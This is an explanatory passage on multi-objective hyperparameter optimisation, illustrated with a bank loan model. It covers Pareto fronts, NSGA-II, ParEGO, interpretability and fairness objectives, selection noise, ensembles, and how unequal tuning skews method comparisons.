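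Fully calculating how much each of n hyperparameters contributed to the gain from tuning requires scores for all 2ⁿ combinations of default and tuned values. For 14 hyperparameters that is 16,384 combinations, so a surrogate model may have to predict most of the scores. The result then depends on the surrogate's accuracy as well as on the chosen defaults. If the calculation uses validation scores from the search, it also attributes to the hyperparameters any part of the selected configuration's gain that was due to luck.

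HyperSHAP divides a model's accuracy over a whole dataset among its hyperparameter settings. This could help a bank decide which settings to tune next time, or show an auditor that most of the gain in accuracy came from the learning rate. But an applicant who was refused a loan needs to know how income, debt and other details affected one prediction, which HyperSHAP does not show.

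## Can the search itself be made to select reliable models?

A search can select for robustness, simplicity or fairness if a program measures that property in every trial. The bank then has to decide how the search should weigh the property against accuracy. It can use a constraint, a weighted sum or a Pareto front, and these can lead to different models from the same trials.

### Constraints, weighted sums and the Pareto front

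Suppose the bank expects some applicants to adjust their applications to get past the threshold. It has trained four models and measured each model's errors on ordinary applications and on applications that an attack program has altered.

| Model | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 40% |
| B | 12% | 20% |
| D | 11% | 30% |
| E | 11% | 27% |

E dominates D because it is just as good on ordinary applications and better under attack. No model dominates A, B or E, so these three form the Pareto front.

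With a constraint, the search minimises one error while keeping the other within a limit. If the bank allows at most 11% ordinary error and minimises error under attack, it gets E. If it allows at most 30% error under attack and minimises ordinary error, D and E tie on ordinary error, and the search may return D. Constraints are easy to explain, but the bank has to set the limit before it knows what error rates are possible. With a limit of 10% ordinary error, it would get A and would not learn that a limit of 11% would have cut the error under attack from 40% to 27%.

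A weighted sum turns both errors into one score:

score = w · ordinary error + (1 − w) · error under attack

The scores are 40 − 32w for A, 20 − 8w for B and 27 − 16w for E. E beats A only if w is below 0.8125, and beats B only if w is above 0.875. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects E. On a graph of the two errors, the straight line from A to B passes through 25% error under attack at 11% ordinary error, and E lies above it at 27%. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* gives the general rule that no weights can reach a part of the front that bends away from the ideal corner, as it does at E. The selection can also change abruptly, since moving w from 0.83 to 0.84 switches it from B to A and doubles the error under attack.

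The third option is to return the whole front and have someone choose a model from it. The bank could compare A, B and E, and pick E if it can accept neither 12% ordinary error nor 40% error under attack. This takes more trials than searching for one model.

### How NSGA-II and ParEGO find a front

Random search can produce a Pareto front without modification. It trains random configurations, scores them on every objective and discards the dominated ones. Other methods use earlier scores to look for better trade-offs.

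NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Zimmer and Karame used to search for resistance to two attacks, works as follows:

1. Train and score a population of configurations, for example 100 random ones.
2. Pick good configurations as parents, mix the settings of each pair, and change some settings at random.
3. Train and score the new configurations.
4. Sort old and new configurations into layers. The first layer contains those that no other configuration dominates. The next contains those that nothing dominates once the first layer is gone, and so on.
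5. Fill the next population from the best layer downwards, then return to step 2.

In the example, A, B and E form the first layer and D the second. If only part of a layer fits, NSGA-II keeps its extreme members and those with the most distant neighbours, which spreads the population along the front.

This sorting becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If the objectives are independent, about 5 of 100 random models are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. With nearly half the population in the first layer, the layers barely help the algorithm choose.

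ParEGO adapts Bayesian optimisation, which needs a single score. It rescales every objective to run from 0 to 1 and draws a new set of weights in each round. With two objectives c₁ and c₂ and weights α₁ and α₂, the score of each past trial is

max(α₁c₁, α₂c₂) + ρ · (α₁c₁ + α₂c₂)

where ρ is a small constant. ParEGO fits its surrogate to these scores, trains the configuration with the highest expected improvement, and draws new weights. Different weights lead it to different parts of the front.

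After rescaling, A is at (0, 1), B at (1, 0), D at (0.75, 0.5) and E at (0.75, 0.35). With both weights at 0.5 and ρ at 0.05, A and B score 0.525, D scores 0.406 and E scores 0.403. E has the lowest score and is selected, although no weighted sum could select it. The maximum alone would leave D and E tied at 0.375, and the small second term breaks the tie.

Bayesian methods usually need fewer trials than evolutionary ones, but no method in the overview was best in every case. On one fairness task, random search outperformed ParEGO.

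### Searching for models that people can read

The depth and number of trees affect a boosted model's readability only indirectly. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) include three more-direct choices in the search space: which features the model may use, which of them may interact, and which must have a monotone effect. A monotone effect of debt, for example, means more debt never lowers the risk score.

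Each configuration sorts the features into groups. One group contains the features the model may not use. Every other group is either monotone or unrestricted, and its features may interact with each other but not with features outside the group. The bank's search might exclude postcode, put debt and income in a monotone group, and give years in work its own group. XGBoost can enforce all these rules while it fits the trees.

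Their search method, EAGGA, follows NSGA-II and changes the groups along with the ordinary hyperparameters. It maximises ROC AUC and minimises three measures of complexity, similar to those of Molnar and colleagues: the share of features used, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features without a guaranteed monotone effect. It uses quick checks of the data to choose promising groups for the first population.

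Schneider, Bischl and Thomas tested EAGGA with XGBoost on 20 two-class datasets, which had 4 to 970 features and 522 to 96,320 records. Each search had eight hours on one processor and used five-fold cross-validation on two thirds of the data. They tested on the remaining third and repeated everything ten times. They compared EAGGA with XGBoost, an elastic net and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), all tuned for AUC alone, and with an untuned random forest. An EBM adds up one curve for each feature and a limited number of pairwise interactions.

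They compared the results by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of models dominates, up to a fixed reference point. In the loan example, with the reference point at 15% ordinary error and 50% error under attack, A and B together dominate an area of 130. Adding E raises this to 143, and adding D changes nothing.

EAGGA's front had a larger hypervolume on every dataset than the competitors' models combined. On average, it contained a model that dominated the EBM in 46% of runs and the tuned XGBoost model in 40%. This comparison favours EAGGA, because each competitor contributed one model tuned only for AUC, while EAGGA could contribute dozens. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas also counted every feature of the EBM and ordinary XGBoost as non-monotone, because neither guarantees monotone effects, although some of the fitted effects may have been monotone.

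A fairer comparison used ParEGO to tune XGBoost for the same four objectives, without the three additional choices. EAGGA usually matched or beat ParEGO, which did better only on datasets with few features. The additional choices therefore help, especially when there are many features to leave out.

The trade-off is easiest to see in their example, which predicts days with high ozone from 72 measurements.

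| Model | AUC | Features used | Pairs that interact | Features not guaranteed monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost tuned for AUC | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| EAGGA, highest AUC | 0.906 | 31 | 15% | 31 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | 0.8% | 72 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| EAGGA, five features | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| EAGGA, highest AUC with all effects monotone | 0.874 | 11 | 0.7% | 0 |

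A model with five features and no interactions came within 0.04 of the best AUC. Among models whose effects were all monotone, the elastic net had an AUC 0.02 higher than the best one EAGGA found, but it used 46 more features. A linear model would therefore be worth including in the search.

The benchmarks did not involve people reading the models. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas acknowledge that a model can score well on all three measures and still be complex, and that experts need to check whether the groups make sense.

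### Fairness as an objective

Banks use classifiers to detect people who open accounts with stolen identities. A false alarm denies an account to a legitimate applicant, and the rate of false alarms can differ between age groups. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, used a dataset of more than 500,000 applications to test whether tuning could reduce this difference. They measured fairness as

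fairness = lowest false-alarm rate of any age group / highest false-alarm rate of any age group

A value of 35% could mean a false-alarm rate of 2% for one group and 5.7% for another. The searches maximised a weighted sum of fairness and recall (the share of fraud the model catches), with the overall false-alarm rate limited to 5%. The table shows test results averaged over 15 runs.

| Tuner | Recall only: recall | Recall only: fairness | With fairness: recall | With fairness: fairness |
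|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1% | 45.0% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Hyperband, equal weights | 68.4% | 35.2% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Hyperband, automatic weights | 68.4% | 35.2% | 64.0% | 74.2% |

Random search and TPE also used equal weights. The automatic version gives more weight to whichever of the two averages has been lower so far. In relative terms, it improved fairness by 111% and reduced recall by 6%, which means the bank would miss 44 more of every 1,000 frauds. All the searches had the same computing budget, so the gain in fairness required no extra training.

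With the same equal weights, recall fell by 5.5 points under random search and 15.8 under Hyperband, so the weights alone did not determine the trade-off. Cruz and colleagues defend the weighted sum on the grounds that the fronts in their data were mostly convex, so few models were in E's position. Most of these researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, and their main dataset is private, but they saw the same overall pattern on public datasets.

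*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) reviews further evidence for this approach. In one study, tuning ordinary algorithms under a fairness constraint worked at least as well as using algorithms designed for fairness. In another, a joint search over architectures and hyperparameters did better than existing methods for reducing bias in face recognition.

But they object that a search can improve a fairness measure without helping anyone. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses 5% of reliable employees and 10% of reliable self-employed applicants. Its fairness by the ratio above is 50%. A search could raise this to 100% by selecting a model that wrongly refuses 10% of each group, which is worse for employees and no better for the self-employed.

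The 5% limit in the fraud study makes this harder, but it also means that approving more applicants from one group can lead to refusing more from another. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the fairer models would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. If the old and new models both use the full 5%, the new ones would refuse about as many more legitimate applicants from the rest of the pool.

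The labels may be unfair too. Some models that predict reoffending learn from arrest records, which leave out many crimes and can reflect biased policing. Equal error rates on such records do not guarantee equal error rates for actual crimes, and no one can measure the difference from the records alone. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, though tuning can help people explore the options. They find a Pareto front more useful for this than a constraint, because it shows how much one objective worsens as another improves and remains useful if the requirements change.

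### Every added score is noisy

Choosing the model with the best of many scores makes it look better than it is, whether the score measures accuracy or a second objective. Measures that compare groups, such as the gap between them or accuracy in the worst-served group, also look worse than the true values even before any selection. If five groups have the same true false-alarm rate of 10%, and the validation set contains 200 legitimate applicants from each, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 5 points on average.

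Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* how noise can affect a whole front. They tuned a random forest on a German dataset of loan applicants, with precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall as objectives. Some models on the validation front were dominated on the test set. Feurer and colleagues therefore computed two test hypervolumes, one for a user who picks well from the returned models and one for a user who picks badly.

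Increasing the number of random trials from 200 to 500 raised the validation hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656. On the test set, the hypervolume rose from 0.627 to 0.638 for the user who picks well, but fell from 0.606 to 0.572 for the one who picks badly. The longer search found better models, but it also returned worse ones that looked just as good on the validation data. This is one search on one dataset, so it shows the problem can occur but not how common it is.

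Adding objectives need not make the scores much less reliable, however. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that if a guarantee holds for each objective separately, it also holds for all of them together with only a small loss of confidence. Take a fixed list of M configurations, N objectives that are averages of values between 0 and 1, and n validation cases. With probability 1 − δ, a standard bound says that no score is further from its true value than

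√( ln(2MN/δ) / (2n) )

The margin depends far more on the amount of data behind each objective than on the number of objectives. With 500 configurations, 2,000 loans and δ = 0.05, it is 5.0 percentage points for one objective and 5.4 for five. If the five objectives are measured only on the 200 self-employed applicants in the validation set, it is 17 points.

More data won't help a search select for a property that nobody measured. A search that scores models against one attack may select models that resist only that attack. Similarly, a model with equal error rates across age groups may still have different error rates for employees and the self-employed. The bank should therefore keep some tests out of the search, such as a different attack or loans from a later year.

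### Keeping several models

A search usually keeps only the model that scores best. An ensemble instead averages the predictions of several models from the search, perhaps with different hyperparameters. Some automated systems, such as Auto-sklearn, build ensembles by default.

Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. For squared error, the relation is exact:

error of the average prediction = average error of the members − variance of their predictions

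Suppose three models give an applicant a 10%, 20% and 30% risk of default, and the applicant repays. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.047. An ensemble that averages their predictions gives 20%, with a squared error of 0.04. The difference of 0.007 is the variance of the three predictions. The ensemble's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors, although here it exceeds the best model's.

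This protects the bank from happening to choose, from many equally accurate models, the one that fails under new conditions. Models with different hyperparameters may also disagree more than models that differ only in their seed, which increases the benefit if accuracy is equal. But if every skin-lesion model relies on ink, they will all fail on photographs without ink. The bank could also send a loan officer the applications on which the models disagree.

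An ensemble is harder to interpret than a single model. Ten boosted models of 800 trees each, for example, make an ensemble of 8,000 trees. Attributions still work, and if the ensemble averages its members' outputs, its SHAP attribution is the average of theirs. If the bank uses the ensemble, this averaged attribution describes the model that makes the decision, whereas the averaged list of genes in Bensmail's study might describe none of the models behind it. An ensemble of linear models is hardly any harder to interpret, since averaging their scores gives another linear model.

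Weight averaging combines several networks into one by averaging their weights. The result is no larger or slower than one of the original networks. However, the networks need the same architecture, so this can't combine models from a search over the number of layers. They usually also need a common starting point. Suppose one network uses its first hidden unit for debt and its second for income, and another does the reverse. Both can be accurate, but each unit in the averaged network mixes debt and income, so the network may be useless. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are better candidates because their units tend to keep the same roles. Averaging leaves only one network to explain, though it doesn't make that network any easier to read.

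### When tuning makes comparisons unreliable

Choosing a reliable method requires fair comparisons, which unequal tuning can distort. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of their configurations is normally distributed with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher tries 100 configurations of the new method and 5 of the old one, and picks the best of each, the new method will lead by about 1.3 points on average. The lead will persist on fresh test data because the selected model really is better, but it comes from the larger search rather than the method.

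The choice of search space can have the same effect. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms for an image network on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the learning rate, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned a constant in Adam called ε, the two were about equal. The conclusion that SGD is better therefore depended on which hyperparameters they tuned.

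The formula for Adam suggests why ε matters so much. Adam changes each weight by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the weight's gradient and v a running average of the squared gradient. If √v is 0.001 for one weight and 0.1 for another, a tiny ε means that Adam divides the second weight's step by a number 100 times as large. With ε = 10, the divisors are 10.001 and 10.1, almost the same, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. A search that includes large values of ε and suitable learning rates therefore gives Adam a way to imitate its competitor.

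Repeating the runs with more seeds would not have exposed the problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that a difference can be statistically significant within each search space and still depend on which space the researcher chose. They propose accepting a conclusion only if no search within a stated time budget could have led to the opposite one, and they develop a version of random search that meets this standard.

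Unequal tuning also affects claims about large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared newer training algorithms with a carefully tuned version of Adam and found smaller advantages than earlier work had claimed.

### What a report should state

A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell whether it reflects a better method, a longer search or luck. To separate these, a report needs to state at least five things. For the loan model, they might look like this:

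| Item | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Tree depth 1 to 8, learning rate 0.001 to 0.3 on a logarithmic scale; the bank fixed both ranges before seeing any scores | Whether competing methods had similar freedom, and whether the best value lies at the edge of its range |
| Budget | 200 trials per method with five-fold cross-validation, so 1,000 fits, including failed trials | How much of the gain could come from searching longer |
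| Selection rule | Lowest log loss among models that wrongly refuse at most 10% of reliable applicants in every group | Which properties the search selected for and which it ignored |
| Seeds | Ten retrainings of the chosen configuration, with the average and range of every measure | Whether the result depends on one lucky run |
| Untouched tests | 2,000 random loans and all loans from the following year, used only after the final choice | How well the model works on new data, both similar and different |

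The budget should also cover choices made by hand. If the bank picks its model from a Pareto front, it should record in the selection rule who chose the model and why, and include the other models on the front in the report.

These details let someone else repeat the search, but repeating it also repeats any poor choice of search space. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes this point about reproducibility in general, and argues that researchers should explain how they chose the search settings. A reader could then run a second search with different but equally reasonable ranges and see whether the same method still performs best.
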